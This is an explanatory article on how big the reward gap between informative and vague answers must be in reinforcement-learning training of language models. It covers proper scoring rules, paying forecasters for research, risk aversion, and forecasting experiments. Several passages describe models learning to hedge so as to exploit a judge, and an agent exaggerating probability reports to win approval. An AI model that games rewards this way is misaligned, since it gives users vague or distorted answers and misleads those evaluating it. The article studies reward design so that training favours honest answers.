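# How large the reward gap between informative and uninformative answers must be in training

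## What the reward gap is and why its size matters

The reward gap is the expected reward of an informative answer minus the expected reward of an uninformative answer to the same question. An uninformative answer tells the reader nothing beyond what people knew before anyone studied the question. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure gives each of the model's answers a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring answers more likely. This process doesn't favour specific answers if vague ones score just as well, and it teaches the model to be vague if they score better. The harder case is a small positive gap, where what the model learns depends on how the gap compares with everything else that acts on the model during training. Meteorologists, statisticians and economists worked on a version of this problem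 with human forecasters long before language models existed, and much of the mathematics comes from them.

### One question, three answers

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce by the end of February 2026 that it was suspending or ending its 50% tariffs on Indian goods. The model was given only articles from January 15 or earlier. Suppose a careful reading of those articles supports a probability of 60%.

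A specific answer gives the 60% and the reasons for it. A hedge is an uninformative answer worded so that it can hardly be wrong, such as saying that a suspension is possible but much depends on the trade talks. A base-rate answer repeats the general frequency of an event and ignores the evidence about the particular case. Here it would be 27.0%, the share of events in the training questions that happened. Weather forecasters call their standard version the climatological forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of predicting Seattle's maximum temperature on July 4 from the record of past July 4ths. Such forecasts match the long-run frequencies by construction, but they often lack sharpness, meaning that they leave probability on outcomes that this year's evidence would make unlikely.

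The size of the reward gap, and even its sign, depends on the scoring. Suppose a checker awards 1 to any answer without a false statement and 0 to the rest, and the specific answer is "yes, they will announce it". That answer is right 60% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.6. The hedge earns 1 every time, so the reward gap is −0.4. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, likewise counts a model that answers "No comment" to every question as perfectly truthful, which is why it also measures whether answers are informative.

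Hedging is a problem in current training too. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on models that write image captions, describes a discount on the reward for captions that exploit the judge by hedging. Each hedge beyond an allowance of one per 90 words multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges multiply it by about 0.607. The discount widens the reward gap by lowering the reward for hedged captions.

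### How training uses the gap

A language model in training is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy is the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the best-known training recipe in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between pairs of answers, from people or from other AI systems, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model and adjust the policy towards the answers that score well. A forecast can instead be scored against the actual outcome, and a computer program can be scored with automatic tests.

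Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break the final step into a short loop. The algorithm draws several answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward, compares each reward with the group's average, and then makes the above-average answers likelier and the others less likely. This way of comparing answers comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) calls a new mainstream paradigm. GRPO computes an "advantage" for each answer:

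advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a prompt has eight answers, where two are specific and get a reward of 1, and six are vague and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each specific answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each vague one about −0.58. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

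The loop only compares answers that the model produces. Rad and colleagues show that a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so even an enormous gap cannot make an informative answer more likely if the model never samples it.

Many versions of the method also penalize the policy for drifting from the reference policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as the expected reward minus a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the answers have moved. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, with 64 sampled answers per question. Turtel and colleagues omitted the penalty because it would trade off forecast quality against closeness to the reference policy.

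### Scoring a probability

When an answer is a probability, the reward usually comes from a scoring rule, a function that takes the forecast and the outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest when she reports the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and to McCarthy, who first stated the property clearly in 1956.

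The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the tariff announcement comes and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. If 60% is the right probability, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

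The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the announcement comes and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it does not, for an average of −0.67. The log score has no lower bound. A forecaster who gives one chance in a million to an event that then occurs scores −13.8, whereas the worst possible Brier reward is −1.

Under these two rules, three numerical answers to the tariff question earn the following if the true probability is 60%:

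| Answer | Brier reward if announced | Brier reward if not | Expected Brier reward | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (specific) | −0.160 | −0.360 | −0.240 | −0.673 |
| 50% (numerical hedge) | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 27% (base rate) | −0.533 | −0.073 | −0.349 | −0.911 |

Under the Brier score, the gap between the specific answer and the base-rate answer is 0.109. The gap between the specific answer and a flat 50% is only 0.010. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, answering 50% always scores 0.25, whatever the outcome. One question can therefore have several gaps, depending on which uninformative answer the model would otherwise give. Turtel and colleagues give any output without a usable probability a fixed reward of −1 under the Brier score, so a purely verbal hedge scores as badly as the worst forecast.

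In the two columns for single outcomes, the 60% forecast beats the base rate by 0.373 if the announcement comes and loses to it by 0.287 if it does not. Each training question produces one of these two results, never the average gap of 0.109, and their standard deviation of about 0.32 is three times that gap. Training would need roughly 35 independent questions of this kind for the average advantage to be two standard errors above zero.

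A small change made for convenience can make a proper scoring rule improper. Designers often put a floor under the log score to avoid unlimited penalties. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a log score which treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001 is no longer proper. Someone who is 99.95% sure of an event gets a slightly better expected score by reporting 100%, because the penalty for being wrong is the same either way.

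### Why strict propriety leaves the size open

Strict propriety guarantees that a truthful report has the best expected score, but it sets no minimum on the margin. *Foresight Arena* (2026) derives the margin for the Brier score, where lower is better. If the true probability is *q*, a truthful report has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), and reporting *p* instead adds exactly (*p* − *q*)². In the tariff example, the evidence supports a probability 33 percentage points from the base rate, so the gap is 0.33², or 0.109. Had the articles supported only 30%, the gap would be 0.03², or 0.0009. Halving the distance cuts the gap to a quarter, so evidence that moves a forecast only slightly earns very little reward.

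A designer can make the reward gap as small as she likes while keeping the rule strictly proper. For example, a rule that gives a reward of 1 for any valid forecast plus a thousandth of the Brier reward is strictly proper, but the gap on the tariff question falls to about 0.0001. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) decline to distinguish proper from strictly proper rules because the strictness "can be arbitrarily small". *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) similarly notes that adding an infinitesimal portion of a strictly proper rule to any proper rule makes the sum strictly proper.

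Rules in actual use differ in the same way, though less drastically. Turtel and colleagues tested two members of the beta family, in which a weight function sets where on the probability scale errors are penalized most. The gap between a truthful report and any other is the weight times the distance from the true probability, integrated between the two reports. Their Beta(8,8) rule concentrates its weight near 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 5% and the base rate is 27%. With a uniform weight, which gives half the Brier score, the gap between reporting 5% and reporting 27% is 0.024. Under Beta(8,8), with the same total weight, it is about 0.005, or about a fifth as large, even though both rules are strictly proper.

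### Why a gap needs a scale

Doubling every reward doubles the gap without changing which answer is best. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore treat two scoring rules as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. But the multiple matters to a paid forecaster, since a gap of 0.109 is worth about 11 cents at one dollar a point and $109 at a thousand dollars a point. Li and colleagues note that searching for the rule with the largest gap is meaningless unless the scores are bounded, because otherwise scaling up the scores could always make the gap larger.

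One remedy is to divide the gap by a natural range. Meteorologists do this with skill scores, which Gneiting and Raftery define as the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement an ideal forecast would achieve. With the base rate as the reference and perfect foresight as the ideal, the 60% forecast has an expected skill of 0.109 / 0.349, or 31%. Skill scores are useful for interpreting results but risky as rewards, since they are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

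How much a reward gap matters in training depends on what it competes with, such as the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a choice between two answers, the policy that maximises reward minus this penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of the higher-reward answer by e raised to the power of the gap divided by the penalty coefficient. Suppose the reference policy gives the specific 60% forecast a tenth of the time and the base rate otherwise, with unstandardised Brier rewards and a coefficient of 0.04. A gap of 0.109 multiplies the odds by about 15, which raises the share of specific answers from 10% to 63%. The gap of 0.0009 from the weaker evidence would raise it only to 10.2%. Doubling the rewards without changing the coefficient would raise the 63% to 96%. GRPO cancels a uniform doubling because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, though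 this division has other effects on small gaps.

### What a gap may have to outweigh

A forecaster who must spend time or money to learn something gains from doing so only if the reward gap outweighs what they spend, and scoring rules can be designed to account for this. When training penalizes departures from the reference policy, the penalty also counteracts the gap, most strongly when the original model seldom gives informative answers.

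Noise can hide a reward gap, whether the noise comes from chance in single outcomes or from a checker that passes some bad answers and fails some good ones. An answer may also earn reward for something other than the information it gives. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent whose probability report earns both a strictly proper score and approval for the decision that the report triggers. If approval requires a report of at least 60% and adds 0.04 on the Brier scale, an agent that believes 45% does better to report 60%, because the exaggeration worsens its expected score by only 0.15², or 0.0225.

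## Paying a forecaster to find something out

A company wants to know how likely a new product is to meet its sales target. It hires a forecaster and promises her a payment that depends on her forecast and on the eventual sales. Before doing any work, she would say 50%. A customer survey would move her belief to either 60% or 40%, with equal chances, and would cost her $50. If she cares only about her expected income, she will run the survey only if it raises her expected payment by more than $50.

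Li and colleagues model a company and a forecaster who share a prior, the belief that anyone would hold before the research. The forecaster can do the research or skip it, and only she sees the findings. Her belief after seeing them is called the posterior, and the possible posteriors average out to the prior. If she skips the research, her best report is the prior, so the reward gap is the amount that research adds to her expected payment. Li and colleagues look for the proper scoring rule that has the largest gap while keeping payments between 0 and 1. They can leave the cost of research out of the calculation because the rule with the largest gap makes research worthwhile over the widest range of costs.

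Suppose the company uses the quadratic rule, which pays $1,000 times one minus the Brier score. A forecast of 50% earns the forecaster $750 whatever happens. The survey would raise her expected payment to $760, but the extra $10 is less than the survey costs her, so she skips it. To change her mind, the company would have to raise the maximum payment above $5,000, and it would then pay her more than $3,800 on average.

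A cruder rule works better. The company pays $1,000 if the forecast is on the correct side of 50%, and nothing otherwise. The forecaster can only guess without the survey, so she expects $500. The survey makes her right 60% of the time, which raises her expected payment to $600. The $100 gap is twice the cost of the survey, and the company pays less on average than it would under the quadratic rule.

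### The curve behind a scoring rule

Under any proper rule, a truthful forecaster's expected payment plotted against her belief is a convex curve, meaning that its slope never decreases as her belief rises. A report of 60%, for example, earns one amount if the event happens and another if it does not, so its expected payment is a straight line in the forecaster's true belief. Every possible report has such a line. Under a proper rule, no report has a higher expected payment than the truthful one, so the curve follows the highest line at each belief, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex.

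Conversely, any convex function *u* produces a proper rule. If the forecaster reports *r*, draw the tangent to *u* at *r*. Pay her the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not. With *x* equal to 1 or 0, this is

payment = *u*(*r*) + *u*′(*r*)(*x* − *r*)

The designer can also add to the payment any amount that depends only on the outcome. The quadratic rule uses *u*(*r*) = *r*² and adds such an amount. The rule that pays for being on the correct side of 50% uses the V-shaped function *u*(*r*) = |*r* − 0.5| and adds a constant of 0.5.

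Leaving those added amounts aside, a truthful forecaster with belief *r* expects to earn *u*(*r*). If she repeats the prior she expects *u*(prior), and if she is about to do the research she expects the average of *u* over the posteriors she might reach. The added amounts cancel, which leaves

reward gap = average of *u*(posterior) − *u*(prior)

Chen and Yu (2021) call this quantity the information gain in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*. For the survey, it is (0.6² + 0.4²)/2 − 0.5² = 0.01 under the quadratic rule and (0.1 + 0.1)/2 − 0 = 0.1 under the V-shaped rule.

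The gap depends on how much the slope of *u* changes between the possible posteriors, and where. If *u* is straight there, the gap is zero. Keeping payments between 0 and 1 limits the total change in slope to 2. The quadratic rule's function, *r*², has a slope that rises steadily from 0 to 2, while the slope of the V jumps from −1 to 1 at the prior. In the survey, only changes in slope between 40% and 60% contribute to the gap, and they contribute less the further they are from the prior. A fifth of the quadratic rule's change in slope falls in that range, and on average it counts half as much as a change at the prior, so the rule's gap is a tenth of the V's.

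Li and colleagues prove that a V with its point at the prior is optimal whatever the research might reveal. For a prior μ, the gap is

average of max(posterior − μ, 0) / max(μ, 1 − μ)

The largest possible value is 0.5, which requires a prior of 50% and research that settles the question completely. The designer needs to know the prior but not the range of possible findings.

If the prior is not 50%, the two arms of the V have different slopes. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives a version of the rule that can be applied to the tariff question, which has a base rate of 27%. A forecast above 27% earns 1 if the announcement comes, and a forecast below 27% earns 0.37 if it does not. Otherwise the forecast earns nothing. Someone without evidence expects 0.27 from either forecast. Suppose reading the news moves the forecaster's belief to 60% in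 34% of cases and to 10% in the rest. The V then gives a gap of 0.154, compared with 0.056 under the quadratic rule.

### One rule for every prior

The quadratic rule is the same for every question, so a designer can use it without knowing the prior. However, its gap can be much smaller than the best rule's. Li and colleagues calculate that if the best rule for a particular piece of research has a gap of *c*, the gap under the quadratic rule can be as small as *c*². The customer survey is an example of this worst case, with a gap of 0.1 under the best rule and 0.01 under the quadratic rule.

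The quadratic rule comes closer to the best gap for some other research. Suppose the survey usually reveals nothing, but one time in five it settles the question, moving the belief to 0% or 100% with equal probability. The best gap is still 0.1, but the quadratic rule now gives 0.05. In general, the quadratic gap is at least the best gap multiplied by the standard deviation of the posteriors. The rule is therefore weakest when research reliably moves beliefs a little, and stronger when it occasionally moves them a lot.

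No rule that ignores the prior can do much better than the quadratic rule in the worst case. Li and colleagues show that under any such rule, the gap is at most 32*c*² for some research, even though a rule fitted to the prior would achieve a gap of *c*. This bound only matters when *c* is small. At *c* = 0.01, a more exact version limits the guaranteed gap to about 0.0009, and the quadratic rule guarantees 0.0001.

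Fitting the rule to the prior is risky because the company may have the prior wrong. If it wrongly believes the prior is 35% and puts the point of the V there, both possible survey results fall on the same side of the point. The forecaster would then earn the same payments with or without the survey, so the gap would be zero. Small mistakes are less serious. Li and colleagues prove that an error of ε in the prior reduces the gap by at most 3ε, and a designer can estimate the prior from past cases. Chen and Yu study a designer who has a list of the kinds of research the forecaster might be able to do and wants the largest gap that holds for all of them. If the list is finite, an efficient algorithm finds an optimal function made of straight pieces, which can bend in several places.

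### Many questions at once

Paying for forecasts on many questions by averaging separate scores can almost eliminate the incentive for research. Li and colleagues give an example with *n* questions, each with a prior of 50%. One round of research has a 1/*n* chance of revealing the answer to each question, independently of the others, so it reveals one answer on average. If the designer averages the best separate scores, the gap is 1/(2*n*), because each answer affects only 1/*n* of the payment.

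The alternative is to score only the question on which the forecaster expects to earn the most. She can name that question herself and forecast only that one. She then earns the full reward whenever her research reveals at least one answer. The gap is ½(1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ), which never falls below 0.316.

| Number of questions | Gap from averaging | Gap from scoring the best-known question |
|---|---|---|
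| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.326 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.317 |

Scoring a question picked at random doesn't help, because the expected payment then equals the average over all questions. Letting the forecaster choose which question to score works beyond this example. Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable scoring rule for each question, it achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gap, even if the answers to different questions are correlated.

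The result assumes that the forecaster does all of the research or none of it. If she could study the questions one by one, she might stop after finding a single answer. Li and colleagues describe a later extension by Hartline and co-authors in which the forecaster can study each question separately. Its rule requires correct predictions on several questions, and the number depends on the setting.

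### The margin for honest reporting

A forecaster who has done the research should also lose something if she misreports what she found. If she believes *p* but reports *r*, her expected payment is the height at *p* of the tangent drawn at *r*. A truthful report would earn the height of the curve at *p*, and the difference is her penalty for misreporting. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is again the squared distance, (*p* − *r*)², so reporting 55% when she believes 60% costs her 0.0025, or $2.50 if the maximum payment is $1,000. Under the V, the same misreport costs her nothing, because every forecast above 50% earns the same payments.

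Strong convexity measures this penalty. A function is strongly convex with factor *m* if it lies above each of its tangents by at least *m*/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. For *r*², *m* is 2. Strong convexity also means that research raises the expected reward by at least *m*/2 times the variance of the posteriors, whatever the prior.

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* uses strong convexity to limit how far an expert with a private interest will stray from her belief. In his example, a company's strategy officer asks a division head to forecast demand for a new product. The division head would gain influence if the company developed it. The officer pays her according to a proper scoring rule, minus the private benefit she gets from the decision. If he knows each possible benefit only to within a range of width δ, she may still gain by misreporting,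 but by no more than δ if he estimates every benefit the same way, such as by always taking the bottom of the range. Her best report then lies within √(2δ/*m*) of her true belief, where *m* measures how strongly convex the scoring rule is.

With *m* = 2 and δ = 0.0025, that distance is 5 percentage points. Halving it would require *m* to be four times as large. Payments between 0 and 1 can't achieve this across the whole probability scale, because the quadratic rule already uses all the convexity they allow. But the officer doesn't need the same precision everywhere, since a misreport harms him only if it changes his decision. Boutilier suggests concentrating the convexity around the probabilities at which the decision would switch.

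A rule can thus reward research strongly and honest reporting weakly. A designer can mix the two rules, for example by paying 95% of the V-shaped score plus 5% of the quadratic score:

| | Quadratic | V at 50% | 95% V, 5% quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap if research moves belief to 40% or 60% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0955 |
| Gap if research settles the question one time in five | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0975 |
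| Cost of reporting 55% when the belief is 60% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.000125 |

The mixture is strictly proper and keeps nearly all of the reward gap for doing research. But with a maximum payment of $1,000, shifting the forecast by 5 points would cost the forecaster only about 13 cents, so even a slight wish to sound cautious could outweigh that loss.

### Paying for more precision

Forecasters can often choose how much research to do. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study this choice with a biased coin. The forecaster must give the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow, and at first she considers every bias equally likely. She can flip the coin today as often as she likes, at a cost of *c* per flip, and she chooses when to stop to maximize her expected reward minus her costs. To compare scoring rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues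 scale them so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a forecaster who knew the coin's bias would earn 1 on average across all biases.

Under the quadratic rule, the first flip moves her belief from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3 and adds 0.333 to her expected reward. The second flip adds 0.167. After many flips, the gain from one more is about

*p*(1 − *p*)*u*″(*p*) / (2*n*²)

where *p* is the coin's bias, *n* is the number of flips so far and *u*″ is the curvature of the convex function. Ten times as many flips make the next one worth a hundredth as much. If each flip costs 0.0001, a forecaster with a fair coin stops after about 170 flips, and her average error over all possible coins is about 2.6 percentage points.

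The average error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per flip, so halving the error requires either cutting the cost per flip to a sixteenth or making the rewards sixteen times as large.

Neyman and colleagues derive an index that predicts the average error under each rule when flips are cheap. It averages the fourth root of *x*(1 − *x*)/*u*″(*x*) over all biases *x*, and lower values are better. The best possible rule scores 0.253, the log rule 0.260, the quadratic rule 0.279 and the spherical rule, another common choice, 0.296. The quadratic rule's error is therefore about 10% larger than the best rule's. This difference is much smaller than the tenfold one in the survey example, partly because the index depends only on the fourth root of the curvature. The index is exact only as the cost of a flip approaches zero, but simulations with higher costs gave qualitatively similar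 results.

The V performs badly here because it is straight on either side of its point. Once the forecaster is confident that the coin favours heads, she gains almost nothing by learning whether the probability is 70% or 90%. The V is the best rule for buying one piece of research with a known starting point, but a buyer who wants a precise number needs a rule that curves across the whole scale.

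Chen and Yu also find support for the standard rules when research continues indefinitely. They limit the expected payment rather than each individual payment, which lets them include the log rule despite its unlimited penalties. They compare smooth rules by the smallest gap each guarantees as the research goes on. The log rule is best for coin flips of this kind, and the quadratic rule for a more general class of problems in which each new finding changes beliefs less and less.

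### When the forecaster dislikes risk

All of these results assume that the forecaster cares only about her expected payment. But many people are risk averse, meaning they would accept a lower expected payment for more certainty. Liu and Saona illustrate this with a quadratic rule that pays up to 100. A forecaster who believes 75% and says so earns 93.75 if the event happens and 43.75 if it does not, or 81.25 on average. If she reports 50% instead, she earns 75 for certain. Reporting her true belief earns 6.25 more on average, but a sufficiently risk-averse forecaster will prefer the certain 75 and give an uninformative answer even though she knows something useful.

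*Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that, under the standard proper rules, a risk-averse forecaster predicting an event with two possible outcomes moves her report from her true belief towards 50%. The more risk averse she is, the further she moves it. With more than two outcomes, the reported probabilities become more similar, although a single probability can move away from the even split. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster who believes 30%, 5% and 65% raises the 30% to about 35%, past the even split of 33%.

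Lowering the stakes can reduce this shading, but it also reduces the incentive for research. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give an exact formula for the log rule when the forecaster has exponential utility, a standard model in which her aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. She reports her true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + α*b*), where α measures her risk aversion and *b* is the multiplier on the score. If α*b* = 1, a belief of 75% becomes a report of 63%. Cutting the payments to a tenth brings the report up to 73% but also cuts a truthful forecaster's reward gap to a tenth, so research that was worth doing before may no longer be.

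Evidence from experiments is harder to interpret, because a moderate forecast can come from a moderate belief or from a strong belief that the forecaster has understated. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller discuss an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter, who used the quadratic rule to ask players in repeated two-person games what they expected their opponents to do. The players' forecasts were extreme and volatile. Palfrey and Wang later paid new participants to predict the moves from those games. Reports were most spread out under a linear rule, which is not proper, and seemed better calibrated under the quadratic and log rules. One explanation is that proper rules encouraged more accurate reports. Arguing from theory alone, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest another, that people overreact to recent events and risk aversion hides part of the overreaction by pulling their reports towards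 the centre.

If the designer knows exactly how the forecaster values money, he can adjust the payments so that truthful reporting maximizes her expected utility. A second remedy is to pay her in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. In the example above, she would have an 81.25% chance of the prize if she reported honestly and a 75% chance if she reported 50%, so she should prefer honesty however risk averse she is. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller say the evidence is mixed on whether lottery tickets work in practice.

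Another way to avoid the problem is to pay one amount if the forecast is on the correct side of 50% and a smaller amount if it isn't. Both sides offer the same two payments, so even a very risk-averse forecaster prefers the side she thinks more likely. Liu and Saona show that, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%, every fixed-payment rule that is proper for all degrees of risk aversion in their model either has this form or ignores the report. A rule of this form reveals which outcome the forecaster considers more likely, but not her exact probability.

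Risk aversion also changes how much she would pay for research. Suppose research moves her belief from 50% to either 75% or 25%, and she earns 1 for picking the correct side. A risk-neutral forecaster would pay up to 0.25 for it. Liu and Saona calculate that a moderately risk-averse one would pay slightly more, about 0.263, because the research makes her payment more certain as well as larger on average. The amount falls towards zero at extreme levels of risk aversion, because the research still leaves a 25% chance of earning nothing.

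### Scoring written reviews

Li and colleagues developed their theory because standard scoring rules had failed to motivate students grading one another's homework. In their scheme, each student reads a submission and predicts whether the instructor will find that it meets each criterion on a list. A student who hasn't read the submission can just give the class average as a prediction.

Suppose that 80% of the class's proofs by induction include a base case, the first step that such a proof requires. The V-shaped rule that Li and colleagues propose for this setting gives these scores:

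| Student's prediction | Score if the base case is there | Score if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the class average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| More likely to be there than average | 0.625 | 0 |
| Less likely to be there than average | 0.375 | 1 |

A student who hasn't read the proof expects a score of 0.5 whichever of the three predictions they make. A student who reads it and always judges correctly expects 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, so the gap is 0.2. The rule gives the highest score for spotting an uncommon mistake. If there are several criteria, it scores only the one on which the student expects to do best. An instructor who checks only half of the submissions halves the gap.

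A language model could extend this scheme to reviews written in ordinary prose. It would compare the student's review with the instructor's and record, for each criterion, whether the student reports a problem, says the criterion is met or gives no clear opinion. If a missing opinion counted as a repeat of the class average, it would always score 0.5. A review saying the argument is mostly clear but some steps need more detail would then earn 0.5 whatever the instructor found. The checker in the tariff example would have given such a hedge full marks.

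The language model would have to read the reviews accurately. If it misread 10% of claims that the base case is there as claims that it is missing, and vice versa, the careful student's expected score would fall from 0.7 to 0.66. The vague review would still earn 0.5, so the gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.16.

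## Training language models to forecast real events

A language model rewarded for forecasting news events can repeat how often such events generally happen instead of using evidence about each one. Whether training teaches it to do better depends on how much more reward it earns by using the evidence. Turtel and colleagues measured this most directly. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper scoring rules, one at a time, and kept the questions, the starting model and the training settings the same.

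The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. Each asked whether something would happen over the next 7 to 90 days, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. Summaries of earlier news articles accompanied each question. The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965. The model wrote eight answers to each training question, each ending in a probability.

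The scoring rules were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, and two members of the beta family. The spherical score divides *p*, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Beta(2,8) penalizes errors most at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) does so near 50%.

| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average tokens per answer |
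|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |

Calibration error is the average difference between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, with the forecasts sorted into ten bins. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't, so a constant forecast scores 0.5.

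Training improved the Brier score under every rule. The ranking of the rules is much less certain, because the main comparison used only one random seed per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three seeds each, the order reversed, with an average Brier score of 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. The three Brier-reward runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than that between the four best rules in the table. Scoring one forecast per question instead of five also changes the order, putting Beta(2,8) narrowly first.

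The weak result for Beta(8,8) is easier to believe because theory predicts it. Most events in the data didn't happen, so many of the right answers are low probabilities, where Beta(8,8) gives much smaller reward gaps than the Brier score. The model trained with Beta(8,8) ended up almost as badly calibrated as the untrained model. But this was only one run, and Turtel and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each rule.

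### How large the gap was

In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened. A forecaster who answered 28.5% to every question would have a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715, or about 0.204. A model could have learned only the training set's frequency, 27.0%, but answering that every time would raise the score by just 0.0002.

The untrained model scored 0.186, a reward gap of about 0.018 over the base-rate answer. The best trained model scored 0.165, which widened the gap to 0.039. On the log score, the base-rate answer earned −0.598, the untrained model −0.559 and the log-trained model −0.513. Even before training, then, using the articles earned more reward on average than giving the base rate.

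A perfectly calibrated forecaster's gap over the base rate equals the variance of her forecasts, so she would have a gap of 0.039 if her forecasts typically lay about 20 percentage points from the base rate. This gap is 19% of the distance between the base-rate answer and perfect foresight, up from 9% before training.

But some of the improvement didn't come from better use of evidence. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split the improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in the forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the part that doesn't. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative number means the forecasts got worse in that respect.

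| Reward used in training | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

Reducing bias contributes most to the improvement under every scoring rule. A model can reduce bias by learning how often such events generally happen, without getting better at reading the articles. With the Brier reward, less bias contributed about 0.011 on the Brier scale and more information about 0.007. With the log reward, more information contributed only about 0.002.

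This contrast between the two rewards held up better than the ranking by total score. Across the three-seed runs, the Brier reward gave 2.46 points more information than the log reward but did worse by 1.19 points on bias and 2.28 points on noise. Two rewards can therefore produce forecasters with nearly the same average score, even though one forecaster has learned more from the evidence and the other is steadier.

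### Learning from single outcomes

Each training question has only one outcome, so luck often decides which of the eight answers gets the highest reward. On the tariff question, it would take about 35 similar questions to separate the 60% forecast from the base rate by two standard errors. Separating forecasts that are closer together takes far more questions. If the evidence supports 30%, a forecast of 30% scores only 0.01 better on average than one of 40% under the Brier score, and separating them by two standard errors would take roughly 340 questions.

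On 965 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement from training with the Brier reward is 0.012 to 0.031. This interval implies that about 210 questions would be needed to distinguish the trained model from the untrained one at two standard errors.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* isolates the effect of random outcomes using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a small model earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. In another, the correct answer set the probability of a simulated event, and the model's reward depended on whether the event happened. A third version rewarded only the correct format. In two runs with different random outcomes, training on outcomes gave results closer to training on the answers in one run and closer to rewarding only format in the other.

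One way to avoid the noise is to reward the model for matching the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. If the market price is 30%, a forecast of 40% then loses 0.01 every time. The thesis used this method on the 512 most heavily traded questions from the market Polymarket, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. However, closeness to the market price doesn't measure whether a model's forecasts contain information that the price lacks.

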